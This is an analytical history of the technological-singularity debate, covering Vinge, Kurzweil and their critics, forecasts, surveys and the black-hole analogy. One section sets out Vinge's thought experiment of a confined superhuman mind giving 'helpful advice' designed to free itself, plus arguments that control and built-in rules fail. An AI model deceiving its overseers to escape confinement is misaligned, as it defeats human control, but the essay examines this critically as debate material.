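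Vinge varied the strength of the claim over the years. In about 1995 he told the journalist Kevin Kelly that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point" (Kelly, *Singular Visionary*). After the criticism of 1998, he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past" (Vinge, 1998, *Singularity*). By 2007 he was comparing people who try to imagine the singularity to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. Hanson, impatient with the weaker claim of 1998, concluded that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (quoted in Lorrey, 1998, *Re*). That is a fair summary, but the weaker claim has the advantage of leaving room for forecasts, including forecasts about control.

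Some participants in the debate preferred the word "horizon", meaning a limit that moves away as one walks towards it. In another message in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) agreed that the singularity would look like a horizon to somebody who became superhuman along the way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and because "horizon" suggests that the traveller stays the same person. He compared the change to a four-celled embryo growing into a child, which few people would describe as an embryo reaching its horizon.

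### What von Neumann's version lacked

In the 1993 paper, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge writes. Without superhumanity, he argues, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cites the molecular biologist Gunther Stent for this, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted an end to progress.

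Vinge's reasoning seems to be that human minds can take in only so much. If technology accelerates while minds stay the same, inventions pile up faster than anyone can use them, and people go on wanting much the same things as before. A forecaster can then still draw on history, as von Neumann did with Gibbon. Superhuman minds would remove the constant that such forecasts rely on. For Vinge, then, the break comes from a change in who is doing the thinking, and faster invention alone would not cause it.

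The transition therefore need not be fast, although Vinge expected it to be. In 2003 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he allowed that people might even disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. A century-long change with no agreed beginning is hard to describe as a point on any curve, but it would still be a singularity in Vinge's sense because it would end with superhuman minds.

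### "Beyond any hope of control"

In 1993, Vinge expected the change to throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", in an exponential runaway "beyond any hope of control". "Control" could refer to the pace of events or to the machines, and Vinge discusses both in the paper. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Good had said that the benefits depended on the machine being docile. Vinge answered that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

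Unlike the rabbits in the comparison, which did not design people, humans would design the superhuman machine and might be able to make it care about them. Vinge therefore needs separate arguments that its designers could not keep it under control, and he gives two.

Vinge first argues against confinement. K. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds that pass outside. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of her own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set her free. She is only "weakly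 superhuman", because her mind is ordinary except for its speed. A strongly superhuman mind would also be better in kind, as a human mind is better than a dog's. Vinge doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

The masters have more power in this story than Vinge gives them. They can ignore the advice, or spend a year checking it while a million years pass for the prisoner. They can also limit their requests to things that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. But the more they restrict themselves, the less they gain from having the prisoner. The example shows that safe confinement makes the prisoner less useful, but not that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". It also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, as any human would, though a designed mind might not.

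The other argument concerns rules built into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Vinge thinks that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. In this argument, the danger comes from builders leaving the rules out for fear of falling behind other builders, not from machines breaking them. Vinge still finds Asimov's dream attractive. He pictures a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, who could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time to itself.

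If neither safeguard works, Vinge thinks the result could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction is one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening. Superhuman beings would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as components in larger systems. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today, and they might be the nearest thing to human beings left. Vinge recalls a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He attributes it to Good, though he could not find the source, and he reports that most of his friends did not believe in it.

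This is a lot of detail about a future that is supposed to lie behind an opaque wall. Vinge wrote in 1998 that he liked to speculate about the posthuman world, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". He can consistently make forecasts and call the future unpredictable if he holds only the weaker claim about prediction, since he can then forecast that people will no longer be in charge while admitting that he cannot tell what will happen to them.

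### Does competition make it inevitable?

Like the case against built-in rules, Vinge's claim that nobody can prevent the singularity depends on competition. He argues that every advance in automation brings so great an economic, military or even artistic advantage that passing laws against these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He concludes that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the danger and is terrified of it.

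This conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Vinge says about control. Competitors race for an advantage that they expect to keep. If a superhuman machine will be nobody's tool, the government that builds it first gains no advantage. Two governments that both believed Vinge would each have a good reason to hold back, as long as each trusted the other to see the danger too.

Vinge could reply that he writes of *every* advance in automation, and that the earlier advances do benefit their owners. The researchers may not know which advance will be the last one. He imagines a team protesting afterwards that all its previous models had been "catatonic" and that it had only been tweaking some parameters. If nobody can tell where the point of losing control lies, each step can make sense for each competitor until one of them passes it. Some may also doubt that there is such a point, or think that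 they alone know how to keep a superhuman machine docile.

The reply makes the singularity likely in a world of mistrustful rivals, but not inevitable. Rivals who don't know where the threshold is can agree to stop well short of it, provided that each can check on the others. States do sometimes give up a military advantage. A week before the symposium, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. But nine states have nuclear weapons today, and one builder would be enough to bring about the singularity. An agreement would be much easier to enforce if the work needed large, conspicuous plants, which inspectors can find, than if it needed only a few clever people with ordinary computers. Competition also doesn't determine when the singularity would happen. If a ban held for fifty years and then collapsed, it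 would have failed to prevent the singularity, but the forecast of 2005 to 2030 would still have been wrong.

### Avalanches and amplified people

Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he immediately adds that people are "the initiators". Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he says, and people have the freedom "to establish initial conditions" that make the outcome less hostile to them. He admits that the right nudge may not be obvious. People who start an avalanche cannot steer or stop it, but they may have some choice about when and where it starts. By analogy, people would lose control once the singularity began, and the outcome would depend on what they had done before then.

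By 2003 he thought that the value of such planning might depend on the speed of the takeoff. A hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for. The most nightmarish kind would come from an arms race between two countries, each with its own secret project. The equivalent of decades of spying would take place in the last few hours, and people would surrender all judgement "to some very destructive goals". A soft takeoff would leave time for planning and careful experiments. He kept the phrase "beyond any hope of control" in the same essay, so he seems to have thought it described the most likely case.

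Vinge also hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, meaning progress through networks and human-computer interfaces, would be a safer path. He thought it very likely that this would be easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of designing a mind. His suggested projects included computer tools for artists, better software for group work, portable interfaces, nerve connections for artificial limbs, and chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers. In the mid-2000s such teams did beat programs playing alone, but chess programs soon became so strong that a human partner now adds very little. Amplification keeps people in charge only while they contribute something that the machine lacks.

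Vinge was disappointed that amplifying human intelligence did not look safer. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human. Even if everything went well, he doubted that the people involved would remain themselves. He thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would repeat itself, and that one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil.

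### If it does not happen

From the start, Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen. In 1993 he mentioned the philosophical arguments of John Searle and Roger Penrose against thinking machines, but he gave more space to the computing power of the brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believe, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. If either the philosophers or this minority were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complicated chip design. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a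 golden age, even though progress would have ended.

Ten years later he thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have all the hardware they need and never learn to organise it. He put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would bring only steady progress in software. Twenty doublings would make the hardware about a million times as powerful but improve the software by only twenty equal steps.

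Vinge took this possibility seriously. When he ranked the possible outcomes in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff first and "no Singularity" second, ahead of intelligence amplification. The reason he gave for "no Singularity" was unmanageable software. He had been writing a novel about that outcome, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), and told Salon in *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* that it takes place in a universe where computers cannot get beyond a certain level. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he predicted that programmers in such a world would have to choose between "software archeology and re-inventing the wheel".

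He also named two trends to watch. One was progress on large software projects, and the other was the use of methods borrowed from biology, which might let people teach or grow a machine instead of specifying it. Today's large neural networks belong to the second trend because engineers train them on examples. They are evidence against the version of his objection in which programmers never get beyond writing software by hand, but they do not prove that training can produce a superhuman mind.

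In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) describes how the singularity could fail to happen. His scenario begins with increasingly spectacular failures of large software projects. Demand for faster chips falls because nobody can use them properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails although no physical limit is in sight. Later generations call this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in 2040 elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking what happened to the singularity.

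He then sketches three futures in which humanity stays human. In one, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, environmental stress makes it more dangerous, and a nuclear war may destroy civilisation in an afternoon. In the "Golden Age", population falls peacefully and living standards rise everywhere. In the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and survivors rebuild it. Vinge finds the wheel much more plausible than the golden age. He still considers the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome", but this is far from calling it inevitable, because it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

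In the talk, Vinge also said that a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, but that without one, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. His main proposal was to establish self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth, which would first require the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold. Settlements would give humanity a better chance of surviving a disaster on Earth. They would also provide evidence of how dangerous an arms race or a changing climate is. People have only one history to learn from, and Vinge hoped that thousands of settlements could one day compare theirs, as doctors compare the histories of their patients.

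## Kurzweil's dated forecast and the technologists' objections, 1999 to 2017

Vinge gave a range of years and ranked "no Singularity" second among the likely outcomes, whereas Ray Kurzweil gave specific dates. Kurzweil, an American inventor known for music synthesizers and a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, began charting technology to judge when his own inventions would become practical. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he forecast that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the singularity in 2045. Over the following years, technologists disputed the curves behind those dates.

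### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that biological evolution and technology both speed up exponentially, because each stage produces better methods that the next stage uses as tools. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money into it, so the growth rate itself grows, which Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth. Any one method eventually exhausts its potential, but then a different method replaces it and the growth continues.

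His best evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, were the fifth technology on the chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to replace it.

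He also applied the law to technology as a whole. If the pace of innovation doubles every decade, he wrote, the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000. Counting each whole decade at the pace reached by its end gives that figure, while a smoothly rising pace gives about fifteen thousand. The larger problem is that nobody can check either number, because technological progress, unlike the price of a computer, has no unit of measurement.

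Even a double exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time, and Kurzweil agrees that the growth rates "will still be finite". In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that it irreversibly transforms human life. He thinks this will look like a rupture in history to people without enhancements.

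### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Since the curve never becomes infinite, Kurzweil needed a threshold from somewhere else, and he took it from the brain. He compared four ways of estimating how much computation would reproduce what all its regions do. As Kurzweil (2006) explains in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, the answers ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the highest to be cautious. The forecast then proceeds as follows:

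1. A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2010, and a $1,000 computer does so by about 2020.
2. Brain scanning doubles in resolution every year, so that scientists can work out how each of the brain's several hundred regions operates. This yields software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.
3. With hardware and software in place, computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge who converses with them in writing cannot tell them from people.
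4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as ten billion brains. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it then adds about a billion times the power of all human brains every year.

Kurzweil set the singularity at this last point, but the curve has no break in 2045. Between 2020 and 2045, the computing power that $1,000 buys has to grow ten-billionfold, doubling every nine months. If he had chosen a million times the power of all human brains instead of a billion, the same curve would have put the singularity in 2037 or 2038.

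Exponential growth also makes the hardware forecast less sensitive to errors. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, the dates slip by only eight to ten years. This isn't true of the software step, because no curve relates the resolution of a brain scan to an understanding of what the brain is doing.

The hardware did fall behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2020 a graphics card costing about $700 performed about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly a two-hundredth of the computing power he had forecast and less than half of even his lowest estimate for the brain. AI developers made up the difference by buying and linking thousands of much more expensive chips.

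### The 2029 date, seen from 2026

In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, Kurzweil said that by 2029 computers would match people in the areas where people were still superior, and then quickly exceed them. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept that date and his date of 2045 for the singularity.

How good Kurzweil's 2029 date looks depends on which Turing test a machine has to pass by then. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the test by 2029. Their rules require three judges to interview the machine and three people for two hours each. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a persona. Machines therefore passed a short Turing test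 about four years early, but a two-hour interview with a suspicious expert is much harder to pass.

Kurzweil has also predicted far more than conversation, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Today's systems write software and prove theorems at a level few people reach, but they are less reliable on long projects without supervision, and robots are still far from doing the work of a nurse or a plumber. In 2005 the date looked eccentric to most AI researchers. Now some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI around then or sooner, while many other experts still think it will take decades.

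Kurzweil predicted that the software would come from reverse engineering the brain, but engineers trained large neural networks on text and images and learned very little from brain scans. He had allowed for other sources of algorithms, and described reverse engineering as something like an existence proof that the software was within reach. Still, if human-level AI does arrive in 2029, that will support his forecast of cheap computation more than his account of how people would use it.

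### Merger and control

Vinge had thought that superhuman machines would be nobody's tools. Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, so the question of which controls the other does not arise. He predicts that billions of "nanobots", robots about the size of blood cells, will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers. The artificial part of each person's intelligence will then at least double every year and come to dominate the biological part, which will stay the same. Kurzweil still calls the result human, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He forecasts that people "will gain power over our fates".

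A passage in Kurzweil's 2001 essay seems to contradict this. He writes that progress will become too fast to follow and "will literally get out of our control", and that people will lose the illusion that they have a hand "on the plug". He then says that the limit applies to unenhanced humans and that enhanced scientists could keep up. The first chapter of his 2005 book reuses much of the essay but leaves out the sentences about control and the plug.

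Kurzweil predicts that superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants to people who decline the implants, though serving them will take up only a trivial part of those minds. His character Molly objects that she will be a "revered pet". The character "Ray" replies that people likewise try to preserve the rain forest, and Molly implies that this effort is failing. Unenhanced people could make requests of such servants but could not correct or stop them. They would lose control but fare well because the machines are kind.

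Even people who merge with machines might not stay in charge. Kurzweil expects artificial intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100. If so, the biological part of a merged mind would contribute almost nothing. There could also be years in which superhuman machines exist and most people have not merged with them, since his schedule has machines matching people in 2029 and quickly passing them, while the merger culminates in 2045. By 2026 machine intelligence had advanced roughly on his schedule, but brain implants had reached only a small number of patients and nobody had built the nanobots. Kurzweil does not rule out disaster, since he expects the singularity to also amplify people's "destructive inclinations". But he forecasts neither the runaway that Vinge described nor the takeover that Good came to expect.

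### Knees and S-curves

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected the next year that exponential curves have no knees. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies technological forecasting, made the same objection.

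An example shows why they are right. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in 1900 and doubles every ten years. On a chart that ends in 1950, the curve reaches 32 and seems to take off in the 1940s, because half of its height comes in the last decade. On a chart that ends in 2000, the curve reaches 1,024 and seems to take off in the 1990s for the same reason, while the whole rise before 1950 lies almost flat in the bottom 3 per cent. The position of the knee therefore depends on where the chart ends.

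Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects differ along the curve. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000. A decade later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million and changed ordinary life, although the curve had the same shape in both periods. This defence is reasonable, but it means that nobody can find the knee by looking at the curve. A forecaster has to know the level at which the quantity begins to matter, and for computing that again depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

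Modis also argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the beginning of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are very hard to tell apart at first. When an exponential forecast reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, the matching logistic curve is at 0.99 per cent. When the exponential reaches 10 per cent, the logistic is at 9.1 per cent, a gap that noisy data can easily hide. When the exponential reaches the ceiling, the logistic is only halfway there, and its growth slows from then on. On this view, when growth first looks explosive, the quantity may grow only about another hundredfold.

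Kurzweil's law already contained his answer. He says that each technology follows an S-curve, and that a succession of S-curves produces the exponential. The chart of 49 machines supports him for the past, since computing's growth had continued through four changes of technology. That does not guarantee it will continue through a fifth, but he also argued that the physical limits of computation lie far beyond what his forecast requires. AI progress to 2026 does not settle this dispute, because an exponential and an S-curve still well below its ceiling both predict rapid growth.

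### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's most disputed chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

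The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had hand-picked the milestones. Several choices do look arbitrary. Telephone, electricity and radio share one point, while human evolution from the first apes has several. Beetles and grasses have none, although they also evolved in that time.

Kurzweil had anticipated the complaint. He combined fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. He also used a condensed list of 28 milestones that Modis had compiled. The agreement shows that the trend does not depend on Kurzweil's own choice of events. But the compilers all lived in recent times, and people divide recent history more finely than the distant past, so combining the lists averages out personal tastes without removing this shared bias.

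Kevin Kelly, the journalist who had interviewed Vinge, went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone draws it. If two historians, one in 1800 and one in 2000, each chose an event from 1,600 years before their own time, then one from 800 years before, and so on, halving the distance each time, each chart would point to the year its historian drew it.

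| Age of event when the list is made | Time to the next event | Date on the 1800 list | Date on the 2000 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 years | 800 years | 200 | 400 |
| 800 years | 400 years | 1000 | 1200 |
| 400 years | 200 years | 1400 | 1600 |
| 200 years | 100 years | 1600 | 1800 |
| 100 years | 50 years | 1700 | 1900 |

Both historians plot the same straight line. If they extend it, the first finds infinitely many events before the end of 1800, and the second before the end of 2000. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's own chart in this way and found that the singularity should already have happened.

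Kelly's argument depends on each historian making a new list. If the historian of 1800 had used the dates in the last column, the points would have bent away from the straight line, and a careful fit would have put the crowding in 2000. A fixed list of events that really did accelerate could therefore point to one particular date, so Kelly's objection holds only if Myers is right that the choice of milestones produces the line.

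Kelly also erred by reading a straight line on this kind of chart as exponential growth. On Kurzweil's chart, the time from an event to the next one is about half the time from that event to the present, for both the origin of life and the personal computer. This pattern is hyperbolic, and the rate of events reaches infinity at the date from which the chart counts back. Exponential growth gives a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

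Kurzweil made this last point in his reply. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a forecaster may not extend a line when time is on a logarithmic scale. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that evolution and technology had accelerated. He added that the singularity was a comparison with an event horizon, so infinity had nothing to do with it. His reply rebuts the prediction that the singularity would come in 2005 or 2006, but it also means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart cannot be used to date the singularity, so Kurzweil's dates have to rest on the price of computing and on the software.

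### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the software step of Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their reasoning. There are three ways to get software as intelligent as a person: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Research on any of these would have to speed up enormously to finish by 2045. But science advances irregularly, and scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study a natural system in more depth. Allen and Greaves called this growing difficulty the "complexity brake".

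They thought duplication would run into the same problem. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because simulating flight also requires knowing how the parts work together. In a passage Kling reprints in *The Complexity Brake*, they added that evolution has precisely shaped every structure in the brain "to do a particular thing", whereas a computer's billions of transistors are identical.

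Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book. His main argument was that the human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. With its repetitions removed, the genome holds 30 to 100 million bytes of information, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections, or at least a million for every byte. Development must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns many times, and experience must supply the remaining detail. This is a good answer to the claim about every structure. It shows that the brain's design is short, but a short design can still be hard to work out.

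Myers had already made a similar complaint in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), writing that Kurzweil had never measured how much scientists knew about the brain or explained how they would reverse-engineer it. He added that exponential growth is not necessarily fast, since a penny in the bank will not become a million dollars in 20 years. The penny would have to double every nine months to do so, the same rate that Kurzweil's forecast for computing requires between 2020 and 2045.

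AI Impacts found too little in the article to decide the matter. To show that researchers will miss a particular date, someone would have to measure both how fast they are progressing and how far they have to go. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that without a deep understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". AI developers have since weakened this argument by taking the third route without that understanding. Training lets engineers build systems whose workings they cannot explain. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, but it has not held back AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected. Systems that nobody understands are also harder to correct, which makes them harder to keep under control.

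### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, granted much more than Allen and Greaves had in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would go on to improve itself exponentially fast. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered him point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He agreed with many of Walsh's premises but thought a singularity more likely than not.

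Walsh adapts Vinge's comparison in his "fast thinking dog" argument, which is that a dog with a faster mind would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment, and that speed sometimes creates an ability. For example, an old processor too slow to recognise live speech could do it if sped up. Evidence since 2016 partly supports him, because using much more computation to train larger networks on more data has produced abilities that smaller systems lacked. But developers used the computation to train new systems, not to run an old one faster, so these results don't test Walsh's claim.

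Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Human intelligence varies widely, and advocates of the singularity rarely say whether a machine must surpass an average person or the cleverest who ever lived. They often reply that humans are the only animals that can design intelligence, but Walsh answered that this assumes people are clever enough to start the process, which is the point in dispute. Yampolskiy suggested that human-level intelligence may be special because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that a computer can. That is true, but an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and laptops do not design their successors.

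Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to learn. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come slowly, from people and not from speech recognisers. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, with Good's argument from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but he conceded that the objection was probably Walsh's best.

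AI progress has weakened this argument more than any of Walsh's others. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had sped up a calculation used in training those models and cut their training time by 1 per cent. AI companies have since given their systems a growing role in developing the next ones. Machines can therefore contribute to better machine learning, though it doesn't follow that their contributions grow from one generation to the next.

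Walsh used diminishing returns to challenge the step that Good left undefended. He argued that gains that keep halving add up to a limited total. Yampolskiy correctly pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, but this sum passes 10 only after more than 12,000 terms. A machine with such gains could improve without limit, but its progress would not be explosive unless each generation also arrived much sooner than the last. Economists have since measured how quickly research becomes harder.

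His two remaining arguments concern limits. The first is that physical laws restrict any machine, and intelligence may have limits of its own, which might lie far above the human level or not much above it. The second is that the time needed to solve some problems grows faster than computing power. A program that finds the best order for visiting a set of towns by checking every order needs 20 times as long for 20 towns as for 19, so exponential growth in computing power would let it add fewer and fewer towns. Yampolskiy answered that the limits may be too distant to matter, and that a machine can be superintelligent without solving impossible problems. AI progress so far has not changed these arguments. People cannot solve those problems either, so the limits could stop runaway improvement at some level without preventing machines from overtaking people first.

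Before the six arguments, Walsh raises what he calls a quibble. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth is linear. Researchers now have many more tests for AI systems than in 2016, but none establishes a natural unit of intelligence.

### What AI researchers thought

Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives a more divided picture. It reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. One question presented the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within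 five years, and asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Exactly half thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and 29 per cent thought the reverse. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and skill at building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting economic growth. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the answers had barely changed, with slightly more than half giving the argument at least an even chance. Researchers in the same survey brought forward their forecasts for human-level AI by more than a decade, but many had evidently not become surer that an explosion would follow.

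Hofstadter's view changed more sharply. He had long believed that machines with human-level minds were very far off, but in a 2023 podcast interview he said that recent AI systems had undermined some of his core beliefs, and that he feared they would soon eclipse humanity and might conceivably destroy it. He was no longer confident about how long machines would take, but his objection to the knee in the curve still holds. His new fear doesn't depend on a knee, because machines that improve at a steady rate can also overtake people.

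## The event-horizon analogy, 1999 to 2007

When Kurzweil told Kelly that infinity had nothing to do with the singularity, he was comparing the transition to the event horizon of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity still work but light cannot escape. Vinge had compared it to the centre, where the equations fail. Other writers had begun to switch from the centre to the event horizon in the late 1990s, mostly without saying so.

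### From the centre to the edge

One early version comes from the extropians, a movement that began in California and hoped technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. *Godling's Glossary*, by someone writing as David Victor de Transend, calls the singularity "the Techno-Rapture" and describes it as a black hole in the extropian worldview, with gravity so intense that "no light can be shed on what lies beyond it". The glossary is undated, but the researcher Anders Sandberg quotes the entry on his *Transhuman Page*, which also links to work from 1998. A boundary that light cannot cross is a horizon rather than a singularity, though the entry does not use the term "event horizon".

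The term "event horizon" was in use by September 1998. In the debate that Hanson organised, Lorrey wrote of the singularity's "event horizon" to mean the limit of anyone's vision of the future.

The image reached a wider audience through *The Clock of the Long Now*, a book by Stewart Brand, who had helped set up a foundation to encourage thinking about the next ten thousand years. One chapter, *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999), explains both the singularity at the centre of a black hole and the event horizon at its edge. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". But for human affairs, Brand puts the limit of foresight at the event horizon. He complains that people treat whatever lies decades away, "beyond the imagined event horizon", as "not just unknown, but unknowable".

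Brand made the event horizon the place where unpredictability begins, which fits awkwardly with Hawking's account in *A Brief History of Time* (1988). Hawking points out that the breakdown of predictability at the singularity does not affect anyone who stays outside the black hole, because no signal from the singularity can reach them. In his account, the horizon protects outsiders from the unpredictability at the centre.

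Brand was mainly interested in how belief in a singularity affects people, whether or not one ever comes. He thought people were already talking about the near future in months instead of years and had come to see haste as a virtue instead of a vice, so that reckless behaviour passed for "swift and decisive action". He gave no evidence beyond his own observation, but the worry is reasonable, since people have less reason to plan for their grandchildren's future if they expect that world to be unrecognisable. *Bruce Sterling* (Brand, 2004), his summary of the novelist's talk "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", opens with the same worry.

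In the 1999 chapter Brand also used a third feature of black holes, the tidal force that stretches a falling traveller. Some people would ride each new technology over the horizon, while others lagged behind, feeling the pull of a technology they could no longer see. The analogy is quite apt as physics because tidal forces come from a difference in pull, and Brand was describing a society whose leading edge accelerates faster than the rest.

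The event horizon has since replaced the centre of the black hole even in accounts of Vinge. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!"*, quotes in full Vinge's 1983 sentence about the "center of a black hole", but then describes his idea as the event horizon. Krüger also says that Vinge returned to this idea in 1993, although Vinge does not mention a horizon in his 1993 paper.

### Kurzweil's case

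In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil still described gravity at the centre of a black hole as infinite. He wrote that other people cited the event horizon as a reason nobody could make sense of what lay beyond it, and he disagreed. He recalled that when he finished his first book in the 1980s, he too had found it hard to imagine what would follow machines more intelligent than people, but that twenty years of thinking about it had changed his mind.

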